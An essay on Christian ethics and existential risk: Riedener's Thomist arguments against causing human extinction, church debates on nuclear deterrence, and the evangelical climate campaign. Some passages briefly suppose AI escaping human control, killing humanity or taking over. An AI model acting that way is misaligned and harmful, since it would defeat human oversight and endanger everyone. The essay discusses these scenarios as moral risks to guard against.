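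The analogy is imperfect because God has not promised any particular driver a safe journey, whereas some Christians think he has promised that humanity will last. Riedener doubts that God's promise after the Flood should give anyone much confidence, because a God who has allowed so much other misery might allow extinction too. He adds that in the Book of Revelation, the nations gather for war just before the earth and the heavens vanish, so the Bible hardly guarantees that humans will not destroy themselves.

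A former Catholic made a stronger objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. He was commenting on *Called to Share the Father’s Love for Humanity’s Future*, an essay by Piotr Wygnanski, a Catholic priest doing doctoral research at Durham University. The creeds say that Christ will come to judge the living and the dead, and Paul writes of believers who will still be alive on that day. If Christ is to find people alive when he comes, humanity cannot die out first.

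Wygnanski replied that a species, like a person, is free to fall short of what God hopes for it. In the essay, he doubts that God would time Christ's return to rescue humans from self-destruction, and he follows theologians who think the date of the end depends partly on what humans do. The commenter answered that the two cases differ because, according to Scripture, some individuals will be lost but humans will still be there when Christ returns.

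The commenter is right about this difference, and a Christian who takes the creed literally has good reason to doubt that humanity will die out first. But the creed promises only that some people will be alive, so a civilizational catastrophe could kill nearly everyone without breaking that promise. The creed also doesn't say how God will keep people alive, and he may do it through their own precautions. In Acts 27, an angel assures Paul during a storm that nobody on his ship will die. When the sailors try to slip away in the ship's boat, Paul still warns the soldiers that they cannot be saved unless the sailors stay, and the soldiers cut the boat loose.

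Early Christians also saw no conflict between trusting God and asking for more time. Wygnanski quotes Tertullian, a Christian writer in Roman Africa, who prayed for the emperors, for peace and for the end of the world to be delayed.

### Harm that nobody intends

The doctrine of double effect holds that it is always wrong to intend an evil effect, but that it can be permissible to cause one that you merely foresee. Scholars usually trace the doctrine to Aquinas, though they disagree about whether he stated it. His example is a man who means to save his own life and kills his attacker in the process. Hardly anyone who builds AI wants to kill people with it, so a developer could appeal to this doctrine and say that he intends to cure diseases and merely foresees a small chance of disaster.

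Riedener rejects the excuse. Whether a good aim justifies a foreseen harm depends on how good the aim is, how bad the harm is, and whether the aim requires the harmful act. A professor, for example, may not speed through a crosswalk to be on time for a faculty meeting. Riedener thinks safety research and international agreements would reduce the danger while giving up little of the benefit, so it is wrong to go ahead without them even if the benefits are large. Aquinas also wrote that a person who kills by accident, without taking due care, is "in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide". Riedener takes this to mean that humans could be guilty of pride even if they destroyed themselves by mistake.

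Riedener has to correct Aquinas, who thought that consequences that follow only rarely and by accident make an act neither better nor worse. A developer who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could take comfort from that. Riedener replies that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they kill passers-by in only 5% of cases. He thinks Aquinas went wrong because he lacked the concept of expected value, which multiplies how good or bad an outcome is by its probability. Riedener is surely right about the stones. But the case for acting on small probabilities is then his own and not Aquinas's, and it relies on some of the multiplication that his three arguments had seemed to avoid.

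Weiss (2017), writing about war, reads Aquinas more strictly, as holding that it is unlawful to cause the death of innocent people in any foreseeable way, whether or not one intends it. Under this rule, a developer could not use any benefit to justify a known danger of mass death. The rule is hard to apply outside war, because anyone who builds a motorway can foresee that people will die on it. A believer who applied it to AI would have to say how likely the deaths must be before they count as foreseeable.

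### Distance in time

Aquinas thought people should love those closest to them more than strangers, and Jesus's example of a neighbour is a wounded man beside the road. A Christian might therefore put today's hungry ahead of people who will live in a thousand years. Riedener accepts that charity may favour those nearby, but denies that this applies to prohibitions. Other things being equal, an act that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as one that will kill someone in a month.

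Riedener has since offered reasons to care less about people in the far future. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a chapter in the 2025 book *Essays on Longtermism*, he argues against the view that the very long-term effects of our actions should almost always decide what we do. He imagines descendants who can sense magnetic fields and enjoy performances in which magnets move around them. He argues that there is something inauthentic about working to bring about such pleasures when people today cannot appreciate them, as there is about praising a soup one cannot taste. He also thinks our influence on those lives would be largely accidental, like that of a sperm donor whose daughter's good life owes much less to his character than to that of the mother who raised her.

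The two positions are compatible if his later reasons limit only the duty to benefit distant people, not the ban on destroying them. He still thinks the United States should spend more on AI safety. But in a footnote he considers whether moral responsibility depends on how far an outcome expresses the person who caused it. If it does, people would also be less responsible for remote harms, and his earlier claim about killing someone in a thousand years would be harder to defend.

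Distance in time weakens only the part of the case that relies on people not yet born. It matters less for AI than it might seem, because Christiano warned about the next three years, and the people who would die in a takeover that soon are already alive.

### Is it a perfect duty?

Riedener's boldest claim is that reducing the risk of extinction is a perfect duty. An imperfect duty leaves people some choice about how to fulfil it. People who give to the poor, for example, can decide whom to help and, within reason, how much to give. A perfect duty allows no such choice. Giving generously to a hospital does not entitle anyone to commit murder. Riedener puts driving humanity extinct in the same category as murder, so humans cannot make up for neglecting the risk by doing good elsewhere. In this view, Christians should reduce the risk even if this leaves them considerably less for ordinary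 charity.

This is convincing when applied to the people who create the danger. If a company recklessly endangers everyone's life, it cannot put that right by donating its profits or by pointing out that its products help doctors.

It is less convincing for everyone else. Riedener asks what humanity owes as a group and explicitly sets aside what each person owes. A nurse who has nothing to do with building AI is not endangering anyone with it, so if she gives money to AI safety research, she is helping to protect people from what others do, which is normally charity. A driver has a perfect duty not to run children over, but not to pay for crossing guards. Riedener suggests that Christians have strong reasons to give to risk reduction instead of, say, disaster relief. For this to be part of a perfect duty, each of them would have to share responsibility for what humanity does. That is plausible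 for an AI company's investors, and perhaps for voters whose government supports the company, but much less so for a farmer in Malawi.

The duty also involves more weighing than the word "perfect" suggests. Riedener bases it on double effect, which requires people to compare the good they intend with the harm they foresee. If slowing AI down would delay medicines and so lead to deaths, that harm must be counted too. He avoids this difficulty by assuming that the precautions require little sacrifice. That assumption is reasonable for safety research, but a pause of a year or more might require a large one. This raises the further question of how a steward should weigh such sacrifices against an uncertain catastrophe.

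Not all three of Riedener's arguments support a prohibition. The duty to continue the species requires action rather than forbidding it. Riedener extends this duty to asteroids, which nobody causes, and concedes that letting one wipe out humanity might be less grave than wiping it out ourselves. The defensible part of his claim is that people who create a risk of extinction must take due care and cannot substitute charity for that care. Other people may still have a strong duty to help stop them, but they can weigh that duty against the needs of the poor.

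### If machines outlive us

Riedener restricts his argument to cases in which humans cause their own extinction and leave no other intelligence behind. He sets aside disasters that humanity survives, and he raises but does not answer the question of what would follow if people turned themselves into a non-human AI. The restriction leaves a large gap when the danger is AI, since an AI that destroyed humanity might well continue to exist.

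The argument from humanity's natural end remains fairly strong. Aquinas had in mind the inclination to have children and preserve the species, and a machine is not a child in that sense. He also thought that each kind of creature has its own end, so the success of machines would not make up for the failure of humans. Riedener wonders whether humans might instead fulfil their end by creating a superior mind, as the perfection of their ingenuity. But for Aquinas the highest use of human reason is to know God, and no humans would be left on earth to do that.

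The argument from pride depends on how the machines take over. If they escaped human control and killed everyone, this would be a very clear case of humans overrating their mastery. If humans deliberately handed the world to them, nobody would have lost control, and the fault would be making a decision that belongs to God. The argument is weakest if the change is slow and voluntary, with each generation having fewer children until no people are left. Nobody would have been killed, so the charge would rest on the prevention of births, which Riedener had to add to Aquinas's account.

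The argument from the image of God faces the most serious difficulty. Aquinas located the image in the intellect, and thought that angels, who have no bodies, bear it too. If a machine could really understand things and know God, it would also seem to bear God's image, and the universe would keep the kind of goodness that makes humans special even if humans died out. Riedener asks whether the universe might even become more valuable with "a more perfect form of reason" in it. A follower of Aquinas can answer that no machine could have an intellect, because the human intellect belongs to a soul that God creates directly. The loss would then be complete, however clever the machines appeared, but the argument would depend on a disputed theory of the mind.

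The idea of stewardship is more useful here than Aquinas's account of the intellect. If "image of God" is the title of an office, as many readers of Genesis think, then intelligence does not qualify a creature to hold it. God gave the office to humans, and a machine that pushed them aside would have no right to it. Nor could humans simply give it away, because God entrusted it to them. The same reasoning covers a case that Riedener leaves out, in which humans keep their children and their intellects but live under the permanent rule of machines. So although stewardship does little to show that humans must exist, it gives believers a good reason not to let anything else take their place.

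### Sacrifices for people who do not exist yet

Many people agree that humanity should protect its future but do nothing about it. In *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger’s Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity’s Future*, Wygnanski (2024) argues that secular ethics cannot motivate them to make the necessary sacrifices. Self-interest gives them little reason to, because future people can do almost nothing for people alive today. It is hard to sympathize with people who may never exist, and loyalty to a group weakens as the group grows. Moral principles raise puzzles, such as how someone who does not exist can have rights.

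Psychology gives this some support. Nautilus' *Yes, We Can Care About People Who Don't Exist Yet* describes research on "intertemporal empathy decline", a tendency to care less about future suffering. Andina and Sacco (2023), in *Emotions for Future People*, put more of the blame on people's tendencies to respond most strongly to victims they can identify and to feel less empathy for those who are different from them. If they are right, many won't make sacrifices for future people until those people seem less abstract and less foreign.

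Wygnanski thinks Ratzinger's theology of history can do this. Ratzinger compared hope for a perfect future society to the fruit that always hung out of Tantalus's reach in the Greek myth, because the people who work for that society never live in it. Eternity is different because it is not a later date, and God's kingdom can already enter the present. Ratzinger also taught that people form one body in Christ, and that the dead remain bound to those they left behind until the whole body is complete. On this view, a Christian is already related to someone who will be born in a thousand years.

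In a later essay, *Longtermism*, Wygnanski complains that Riedener, in a chapter on the far future, shows why concern for distant people is inauthentic but does not ask how people could learn to feel it authentically. Riedener could answer that training our feelings will not tell us what life will be like in a million years. But Christians believe that the greatest good for any human being is to know God, so they think they already know something that would make those distant lives good.

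However, Wygnanski goes too far when he says secular reasoning cannot give people this kind of bond with the future. The Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* describes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea of a "collective afterlife". Scheffler argues that our projects and relationships draw much of their meaning from the expectation that other people will live after us. Someone who starts a long research programme or plants an oak wood therefore has a reason to care about future people, whether or not they believe in God. Wygnanski cites Scheffler with approval and thinks ideas like these could add to Christians' reasons for protecting future generations.

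Religious bonds can also exclude people. Wygnanski acknowledges a finding that religious affiliation is associated with favouring one's own group, and he blames this on fundamentalist forms of Christianity. Even so, people may feel a bond through Christ less strongly toward descendants who belong to another religion or to none.

The best objection is that Ratzinger's theology may give Christians a reason to care for future people without giving them a reason to ensure that there are any. If the dead cannot be fully at peace while others suffer because of them, people have good reason not to leave their descendants a ruined world. But they would cause no such suffering if they had no descendants. And if God's kingdom does not depend on how history turns out, a believer may find the end of history easier to accept, as Augustine did. In *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*,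 Wygnanski argues that a long future is worth wanting because more people could hear the Gospel and become saints, and because Christians might discover forms of prayer and music that nobody can yet imagine. He adds that parents' love begins before their child exists, with the wish to have the child. His argument answers the objection only for someone who already believes that God wants more people to be born.

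## How churches applied the doctrine to nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons made churches consider human extinction decades before Riedener worked out his arguments from Aquinas. At first, some theologians doubted the danger was so great. Bauckham (1985) notes in *Theology after Hiroshima* that Reinhold Niebuhr, a leading American Protestant, thought in 1949 that atomic weapons were unlikely to endanger the whole globe. *Religion and nuclear disarmament* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2007) reports that the World Council of Churches, which brings together Protestant and Orthodox churches, still called for a ban in 1954. By the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, and two groups of American bishops wrote at length about what humans might do to God's creation.

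### The Catholic bishops accept deterrence for a time

In May 1983 the Catholic bishops of the United States adopted *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter to their church on nuclear war. Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms* reported that the vote was 238 to 9. The bishops called people alive then "the first generation since Genesis with the power to virtually destroy God's creation". They wrote that believers had to read Genesis "with a new awareness" because either superpower could now threaten the entire planet. They did not expect God to remove the danger, since they believed that Christ respects human freedom and so does not solve our problems, but sustains people as they "take responsibility for his work of creation".

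The bishops used creation to explain what was at stake, but they reached most of their verdicts through the Christian just war tradition, which forbids soldiers to attack civilians directly or to cause harm out of proportion to the good they defend. The bishops therefore ruled out nuclear attacks on cities, even in retaliation for an attack on American cities. They also opposed starting a nuclear war on any scale, because commanders would probably lose control of it. They applied something close to a precautionary rule by putting the burden of proof on anyone who thought such a war could stay limited. Since nobody had experience of controlling one, they saw no justification for "submitting the human community to this risk".

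Deterrence was harder to judge because its purpose is to prevent war. The bishops asked, "May a nation threaten what it may never do?" They thought it wrong to intend to kill innocent people, even as part of a plan to keep the peace, so they asked the Reagan administration what it intended. William Clark, the national security adviser, replied that the United States did not target the Soviet civilian population "as such". The bishops accepted that this answered their objection about intention, at least in principle, but it did not settle whether the deaths would be proportionate. American planners had identified 60 military targets in Moscow alone. Officials admitted that a large exchange aimed only at military targets might kill nearly as many civilians as deliberate attacks on cities.

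The bishops still accepted deterrence conditionally, partly because they also wanted to protect the freedom and independence of nations. They followed Pope John Paul II, who had told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence could be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. The bishops set three conditions. The United States could keep nuclear weapons only to prevent others from using theirs. It could have enough to deter an attack but could not seek superiority. And it had to use deterrence as a step towards disarmament.

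Some people had urged the bishops to condemn deterrence because any use of the weapons, even by accident, could quickly escalate. The bishops answered that this argument depended on "highly technical judgments about hypothetical events". That seems inconsistent, since they had not accepted the same uncertainty as an excuse from those who wanted to fight a limited nuclear war. The best defence of their position is that a country can refrain from starting a nuclear war, whereas giving up deterrence is also dangerous. When every option is risky, it doesn't help much to put the burden of proof on whoever takes the risk.

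The bishops also declined to advocate unilateral disarmament. They proposed that the United States take limited steps for a fixed period and end them if the Soviet Union did not respond. Their model was John F. Kennedy's 1963 announcement that the United States would stop nuclear testing. The next month Nikita Khrushchev proposed a limited test ban, which led to a treaty.

Catholics could disagree with much of this and remain in good standing, because the bishops said their judgements on particular policies did not bind anyone's conscience. Some bishops wanted to go further and challenge deterrence itself. A group of clergy and laypeople sent its own document to more than 200 people for comment, according to Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Catholic Clergy and Laity*.

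### The Methodist bishops refuse to bless it

The United Methodist bishops made creation the centre of their case in *In Defense of Creation* (1986). They wrote "under the darkening shadows of a threatening nuclear winter", a phrase quoted in Political Theology Network's *On the 25th Anniversary*. Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Scientists publicized it widely in late 1983, after the Catholic bishops had voted. The hypothesis strengthened the argument from creation because it implied that a war between two countries could starve people and animals all over the world.

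According to UM News' *Council of Bishops Adopt God's Renewed Creation*, the Methodist bishops called the world a sacred gift that people should receive and nurture with respect. People who hold the world as a gift have no right to destroy it, and deterrence requires a government to be ready to destroy much of it. The bishops concluded that the threat itself was an offence against God. The Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops' Nuclear Denunciation Goes Beyond Stand of Catholics* described an early draft in which they treated the arms race as an attack on creation and a denial of God's sovereignty, and complained that deterrence had become a dogma.

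In the final version of their letter, the Methodist bishops wrote that deterrence "cannot receive the church's blessing", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops’ Letter on Peace Will Be Read at Services on Sunday*. They also called for a mutual, verifiable freeze on making and deploying nuclear weapons, and opposed Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile defence system. But they did not want the United States to disarm alone, according to an essay from Political Theology Network.

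The two groups of bishops therefore differed less in practice than in their verdicts. Both would have let the United States keep its weapons while it negotiated, though only the Catholics were willing to call this acceptable for the time being. The Methodists' refusal had the advantage that no government could quote them in support of its arsenal. But the weapons would still deter the Soviet Union as long as the United States kept them, whether or not a church approved.

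Paul Ramsey, a Methodist and one of America's best-known Christian ethicists, criticized the Methodist bishops' letter in *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism*. Ramsey (1988) argued that its theological flaws had led to gaps in the moral argument and to "strangely utopian politics". As his title implies, he wanted the bishops to choose between just war and pacifism. Providence (2019) places the book within his lifelong argument against pacifism, in which he held that Christian love does not require Christians to reject all war. Someone who agrees with him has to say which uses of force are permissible and how to restrain an armed enemy. A pacifist can refuse to use force, but must accept what the enemy may then do. The bishops wanted to go beyond both traditions, so they never fully answered either question.

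The theologian Stanley Hauerwas, who wrote an epilogue to Ramsey's book, was a pacifist but also thought the bishops had mixed incompatible positions. According to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *The Hauerwas Theses*, he was troubled by how they treated survival. Pacifists believe that Christians must refuse to kill even when people will die as a result, so they cannot make survival the highest good. The Catholic bishops partly agreed, saying that people must not do evil even to save their own lives or the lives of those they love. If they are right, a steward may have a duty to protect humanity but not be free to use every means of doing so.

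### Kaufman's revision of providence

Gordon Kaufman, a theologian at Harvard, thought that nuclear weapons required Christians to change their idea of God. He made the argument in *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985), based on lectures he had given in Manchester. PASTCF's *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On* (2025), an assessment by the pastor Thomas James, explains his reasoning. What people do has always affected what they and others can do later. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because people can now put an end to all human action. Survivors of earlier catastrophes could learn from what had happened or show compassion to the victims, but extinction would leave nobody to do either.

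Christians had traditionally expected God to end history by defeating evil, but a nuclear war might end it by human decision, with evil undefeated. Kaufman concluded that Christians could no longer count on a God who controls history and guarantees that it ends well. He also thought this belief was dangerous, because people who expect God to prevent the worst are less likely to take full responsibility for preventing it. He kept the word "God" as a reminder of how limited human abilities and values are, and later used it for the creativity through which new things keep appearing in the universe.

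James points out that this later idea weakens Kaufman's original alarm. If God is creativity, God will keep producing beauty and value after humans are gone, and humans were always going to disappear eventually. The idea also makes it harder to argue that humanity must be preserved for God's sake, since a God of this kind has no particular commitment to humans.

Bauckham, who taught at Manchester and discussed the lectures with Kaufman, kept the traditional belief in providence. In *The Genesis Flood and the Nuclear Holocaust*, he agrees that the danger is new. In the story of Noah, only natural forces under God's control could destroy the earth, and now humans can do it too. Like Riedener, Bauckham finds no guarantee of survival in God's promise after the Flood. He argues that God promised only not to destroy the earth himself, and that the writers of Genesis never considered that humans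 might do it. God might even punish people by leaving them to the consequences of what they do.

Bauckham still thinks the promise matters, because it shows that God wants humans and animals to survive in spite of human wickedness. He therefore calls risking extinction a rejection of the value God places on humanity, not a heroic choice of death over surrender. People who work for peace can trust that they are working towards something God wants. Bauckham considers Noah, who saved the animals, the best example of dominion.

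In the later *Ecological Hope in Crisis?*, Bauckham (2013) distinguishes ultimate hope, that God will finally accomplish all his purposes for creation, from hopes for what will happen within history. A Christian can be certain of the first and still fear a nuclear war. In *God and the Nuclear Catastrophe*, Moltmann (1988) rejects another reason for complacency by denying that nuclear annihilation would have any apocalyptic meaning. If he is right, Christians cannot welcome it as the end that the Bible foretells.

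Kaufman's argument is stronger as a warning to believers than as a claim about God. Humans' ability to destroy themselves does not prove that God could not stop them. Faith in providence also need not make people careless, since the Catholic bishops had it and still told people to take responsibility. James makes a similar point, drawing on the theologian Kathryn Tanner, who holds that God acts by strengthening people's ability to act, so they can both trust God and act themselves.

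### Why one premise led to opposed policies

The United Church of Christ, a mainline denomination, also based its idea of a just peace on what God does in creation. Its General Synod pronouncement and proposal for action held that the just-war criteria rule out war under modern conditions, which is nearly the opposite of Ramsey's view. In 1983 the World Council of Churches asked its members to commit themselves to "justice, peace and the integrity of creation", a programme that led to a world meeting in Seoul in 1990. The programme treated poverty, war and damage to nature as connected, so a church that joined could not easily campaign to protect nature while ignoring nuclear weapons. Churches that made this commitment could still disagree about whether deterrence was keeping the peace.

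The Catholic and Methodist bishops agreed that the world is God's and that humans have no right to destroy it. Their main moral disagreement was over whether a government may threaten to do something it must never do. Christians were also divided on two underlying questions of fact, whether deterrence made nuclear war less likely and what would happen if one side disarmed. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 did not settle the first question. John Paul II thought nuclear arms had probably prevented a major war, but he wondered whether they always would. Believers can cite the duty to protect creation to defend deterrence or to condemn it, depending on whether they think it prevents war or drives the arms race.

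Someone who accepts the premise cannot treat nuclear war as a matter for the warring countries alone, or plan to win one as if the damage to everyone else did not count. The premise also gives governments a reason to look for safer alternatives to deterrence even while they depend on it, but it does not establish how quickly they should disarm.

### Effects on opinion and policy

The Catholic bishops wanted to turn public opinion so firmly against nuclear war that no government could treat it as a usable strategy. They got the government's attention, since Clark wrote to them before they had finished the letter. But he explained existing policy in his reply, which contains no evidence that they had changed it.

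Some evidence suggests that the bishops changed opinion. The priest and sociologist Andrew Greeley argued from national surveys that Catholics became more critical of military spending in the year after the letter, while Protestants did not. The comparison is useful because both groups followed the same news, but it cannot show how many Catholics had read or even heard of the letter. Many Protestant churches were also supporting the campaign for a nuclear freeze by then, which makes it difficult to separate the bishops' influence from that of the wider movement.

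The letters had a clearer effect on the churches' own debates. Sojourners' *'Evangelists Of Shalom'* (1986) reported that the Catholic bishops had begun a formal review of whether the conditions for accepting deterrence still held. In 1993 they restated the conditions. USCCB's *Excerpts on Building Cooperative Security* records that some people thought recent arms cuts justified continuing to accept deterrence, while others thought the end of the Soviet threat was a reason to stop. The Church has since extended its teaching on weapons to AI, which Pope Leo XIV wants the world to "disarm".

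Nearly all of the 400 United Methodist congregations in Southern California and Hawaii planned to read their bishops' letter aloud on a single Sunday. But when a Catholic theologian showed the full document to a congregation in Des Moines in 2011, some older members remembered it and knew of no significant follow-up. That is only one congregation, though the bishops had asked churches at every level to support full-time work for peace. In 2009, the United Methodist Council of Bishops issued a successor, *God's Renewed Creation*, which states that God has entrusted the care of creation to everyone and lists weapons alongside poverty, disease and environmental damage as results of human neglect.

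## How creation care became a climate campaign

The American evangelicals who wanted action on climate change had to collect signatures, whereas the Catholic and Methodist bishops could write about nuclear weapons in the name of their churches.

### From endangered species to climate

Conservative evangelicals generally approved of environmentalism around 1970 and understood it as responsible stewardship, according to Branch's review of *The Nature of the Religious Right*. They later lost interest, partly because environmentalists seemed hostile to Christianity and partly because other social issues took up their attention.

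*Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* (Bean and Teles, 2015) traces how a few evangelicals tried to reverse this. In 1993 the Catholic bishops, the National Council of Churches and a Jewish coalition founded a partnership for the environment. They wanted an evangelical member but found no suitable organization, so they invited Ron Sider, an evangelical campaigner for social justice, and others to create one, which became the Evangelical Environmental Network. The network's 1994 declaration, *On the Care of Creation*, treats pollution as a sin and responds as evangelicals already did to sin. Its signers confess that "we have failed in our stewardship of creation" and repent of the damage. Christianity Today's *Environmental Statement* reported nearly 150 signers, including at least 17 presidents of seminaries and colleges.

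The Network's first political fight came in 1996, when conservatives in Congress tried to block the renewal of the Endangered Species Act. Calvin DeWitt, a professor of environmental studies and one of the Network's founders, called the act "the Noah's ark of our day" and accused Congress and special interests of trying to sink it. Newspapers and late-night talk shows took up the story. Many people credited the evangelicals with helping to save the act, though Bean and Teles find it unclear whether the campaign changed any votes. Environmental foundations concluded that a few conservative pastors could draw a lot of attention to a bill.

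Climate was a harder subject than endangered species because people can see an endangered animal, but the connection between their own car and a drought in Africa is indirect. The National Association of Evangelicals also considered environmentalism too controversial, so when the Network paid for a joint conference on creation and the poor in 1999, the Network had to stay off the list of sponsors. Jim Ball, who took over the Network in 2000, thought climate change was the most important environmental issue of the time. In 2002 he drove a hybrid car from Texas to Washington under the slogan "What Would Jesus Drive?", which led to more than 4,000 press reports.

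A quieter event that July, a climate forum at Oxford, mattered more. Its hosts were an American institute that trains evangelicals as environmental scientists and a British Christian group, the John Ray Initiative. John Houghton, an evangelical who had led the scientific assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, spoke at the forum. Richard Cizik, the Association's chief lobbyist, talked with him there and came home describing a "conversion" on climate change. Houghton was unusually well placed to persuade Cizik because he shared his faith and had a deep knowledge of the science.

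In June 2004 the Network, the Association and the magazine Christianity Today brought evangelical leaders together at Sandy Cove, where they promised to seek a consensus statement on climate within twelve months. Cizik told the Los Angeles Times, in *Faith-Based Stance on Environment*, that evangelicals were the Republican Party's base, so Republicans would take note if they began to care about the climate. That October the Association's board adopted a declaration that included protecting creation but did not mention climate change.

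### The Evangelical Climate Initiative

On 8 February 2006, at the National Press Club in Washington, 86 evangelical leaders released *Climate Change: An Evangelical Call to Action* and introduced themselves as the Evangelical Climate Initiative. They made four claims:

1. Humans are changing the climate.
2. The consequences will be significant and will hit the poor hardest.
3. Christian moral convictions demand a response.
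4. Governments, businesses, churches and individuals need to act now.

The signers gave three moral reasons. The first was love of God, and they wrote that "any damage that we do to God's world is an offense against God himself". The second was love of neighbour, including Jesus's command to care for "the least of these" as if they were Jesus himself. The third was stewardship, for which they cited Genesis 1:26-28, and they described climate change as evidence that humans had failed as stewards.

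Two of these reasons depend on the world belonging to God, but in practice the campaign relied mostly on love of neighbour. Ball testified for the Initiative at a Senate hearing in June 2007, published as *An Examination of the Views of Religious Organizations Regarding Global Warming* (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, 2011). He said that global warming was "not primarily an environmental problem" but the major relief and development problem of the century. He described Anna Nangolol, a teenager in north-western Kenya whose family's goats and cattle had stopped multiplying in a long drought. The signers warned that millions of people could die, most of them poor. They did not argue that humanity might die out, so they never had to settle whether a steward's trust includes human survival.

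They wanted a federal law to cut carbon dioxide across the whole economy, using "market-based mechanisms such as a cap-and-trade program". Under cap and trade, a government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit within the limit. The signers endorsed no particular bill. By the time of the hearing, Ball was asking for a cut of 80% by 2050, with protection for property rights and for poor households. None of this follows from Genesis, and the drafters seem to have thought hard about what evangelicals would accept. Katharine Wilkinson, who interviewed the campaign's leaders for her book *Between God and Green* (2012), noticed that the drafters avoided naming the United Nations, probably because some readers feared a world government. They also took care not to suggest that animals matter as much as people.

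The signers included the presidents of 39 evangelical colleges, the heads of the Salvation Army and the aid agency World Vision, and pastors of very large churches, such as Rick Warren, author of the bestseller *The Purpose Driven Life*. Over the next sixteen months 20 more leaders joined and three withdrew, which brought the total to 103.

The Network organized the Initiative, as Christianity Today's *The New Climate Coalition* (2006) reported on the day of the launch. Some accounts wrongly credit the National Association of Evangelicals, but both Ball and Cizik said the Association had never planned to adopt the statement. Its executive committee had told staff not to go beyond existing policy, because "global warming is not a consensus issue". Crediting the Association is an easy mistake because, by one informed count, 34 of the signers sat on its board or executive committee, and Cizik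 had signed an early version. In January 2007 he also presented a joint appeal with scientists from Harvard Medical School as a project of the Association. But Leith Anderson, a signer who was by then the Association's president, confirmed in December 2008 that it had no position on global warming or emissions.

### The backlash

Opponents organized before the launch. In January 2006 James Dobson of Focus on the Family, Chuck Colson of Prison Fellowship and 20 other evangelical leaders asked the Association not to take an official position on climate change. They said evangelicals disagreed about its cause, its severity and what to do about it. The Interfaith Stewardship Alliance, a group of free-market religious conservatives that soon became the Cornwall Alliance, then called the leaders of member denominations. Cizik took his name off the statement. Dobson later told his radio audience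 that the issue would divide evangelicals and "destroy the U.S. economy".

Bean and Teles attribute the strength of this reaction to party politics. Evangelicals had been a core group in the Republican coalition since the 1970s, and each group expected the others to keep their own members in line. Limits on carbon threatened energy companies and offended believers in free markets. Barrett Duke, who directed policy for the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, recalled that economic conservatives were more worried about Cizik than religious leaders were. The Initiative also threatened the authority of people like Dobson to define evangelicals' main concerns as abortion, sexual morality and religious liberty.

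Politics does not explain everything. Duke says he asked himself what would follow if the scientists were right, and concluded that their remedy would eliminate millions of jobs and keep poor countries poor. He may have been wrong about the economics, but he was arguing from love of neighbour, as the Initiative mainly did.

Other critics objected to the source of the campaign's funding. The Hewlett Foundation, which also gave millions of dollars to Planned Parenthood, had designated $475,000 for the Initiative, and the campaigners spent it on advertising. The anti-abortion group Operation Rescue told them to return the money, according to Baptist Press. A researcher at the Acton Institute, a conservative think tank, feared that organizations with contempt for evangelicals' beliefs were exploiting well-meaning leaders. Jim Jewell, the Initiative's spokesman, replied that the signers had played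 no part in accepting the grant and that money spent on climate advertisements could not pay for abortions. But he did not know whether anyone had looked into Hewlett's other grants before accepting this one.

The charge that the campaign took money from a funder of abortion was bound to hurt it. Most churchgoers cannot check climate science themselves and have to decide whom to trust, and many evangelicals would not trust anyone who took such money. The source of a grant has no bearing on whether the climate is warming, and the campaign's opponents also had backers with a stake in the debate. A policy group founded to oppose environmentalism helped start the Interfaith Stewardship Alliance, and Baptist News Global reports that Shell's foundation gave money to Focus on the Family.

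Senators from both parties quoted scripture or religious tradition at the hearing where Ball testified. Barbara Boxer, the Democratic chair, recited the rabbinic warning that nobody will repair the world after us. James Inhofe, the senior Republican, quoted Paul on people who worship creation instead of God. He called the idea behind the campaign "divide and conquer", a way of making evangelicals worry about the environment instead of abortion and gay marriage.

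In 2007 Dobson and 24 others asked the Association's board to restrain Cizik or accept his resignation, but the board kept him. In March 2008 Jonathan Merritt, a young Southern Baptist writer, persuaded the president of the Southern Baptist Convention and several of its past leaders to sign a climate declaration of their own. Merritt says that just before the launch Richard Land, the head of Duke's commission, sent him a message threatening to email every Southern Baptist to dispute Merritt's right to speak for them.

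In December 2008, Cizik told a radio interviewer that he supported civil unions for same-sex couples, and he resigned nine days later. Bean and Teles write that the Association forced him out, and in one passage they connect this with his work on climate. Cizik later called his departure "a sum total of everything". Civil unions were surely the trigger, since the board had refused to remove him over climate the year before, but by then he had few conservative allies who might have saved him.

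In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill with eight Republican votes, and that autumn the Republican senator Lindsey Graham called for a Senate version. In the summer of 2010 Graham announced that he no longer found the science persuasive, and the bill failed in July. By then, Republicans had adopted a strategy of refusing to cooperate with President Obama on anything, and activists in the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, threatened to run candidates against Republicans who cooperated. The Cornwall Alliance sent churches a video series called *Resisting the Green Dragon*, which presented environmentalism as a danger to the faith. Even Pat Robertson, a television preacher who had appeared in an advertisement for climate action in 2008, was denying climate change by 2012.

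Evangelicals were only partly responsible for the bill's failure. Its supporters had always expected some Democrats from coal states to vote against it, so they needed Republican votes. The Initiative was supposed to make it safer for Republicans to support the bill, but by 2010 it could no longer do that.

### Why congregations did not follow

The Network planned to persuade national leaders first and let the ideas "trickle down" to ordinary believers. When Wilkinson held discussions in churches in 2007, a year after the statement's launch, many people were hearing of it for the first time. She was not surprised, explaining in Christianity Today's *Did Evangelicals Change the Climate Change Conversation?* (2012) that the campaigners had concentrated on Congress and the media, and that evangelicals have no hierarchy to pass a message down.

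Many of the leaders had not moved very far either. Andy Crouch, an editor at Christianity Today, told Wilkinson he was "just part of the shimmering penumbra of signatures". Joel Hunter, pastor of a Florida church with more than 20,000 members, was one of the Initiative's best-known supporters, but the assistant pastor who ran his church's creation care work avoided mentioning climate change in case it put people off. An evangelical pastor keeps his authority by keeping his followers, so he risked much more by preaching about climate change than by signing a statement.

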